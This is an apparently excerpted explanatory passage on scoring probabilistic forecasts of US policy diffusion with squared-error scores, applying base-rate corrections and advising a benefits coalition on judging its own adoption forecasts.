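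Connor and Clauset published forecasts that can now be scored. They assumed that the number of states with a policy grows along an S-shaped curve, and estimated when two policies would become national. Using all the adoptions up to 2018, they gave a 35.7% chance that the United States would legalise recreational marijuana nationally by the end of 2022, and a 41.8% chance that "stand your ground" laws, which let people use force in self-defence without first trying to retreat, would become national by then. Neither happened, so the forecasts have squared errors of 0.13 and 0.17, where lower is better. Giving each policy a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, and giving each a 5% chance would have scored 0.0025.

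Their method assumed that every policy eventually becomes national, although only 48% of the policies in their data had. Multiplying the two forecasts by 0.48 would have lowered them to about 17% and 20%, and improved the scores to roughly 0.03 and 0.04. The benefits coalition can use the same correction. Before asking when Parliament will adopt the staff test, it should ask how often Parliament adopts such proposals at all.

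If all four predictions in the table come true, the theories will have an average score of 0.04 and the simple rule 0.35. If frontier laws stop spreading, the theories will score 0.72 on the first prediction and the rule 0.04. Four predictions are too few to separate skill from luck. Even if the theories' probabilities are exactly right and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all four come true is only about 40%.

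The coalition's own record of the councils it approaches would provide more evidence, and sooner. Suppose it forecasts a 5% chance of adoption within a year for each of 40 councils. If that forecast is right, the coalition should expect two adoptions, though there is still about a 13% chance of none. The chance of five or more is only about 5%, so that result would give the coalition good reason to think its estimate was too low and to approach more councils the following year.
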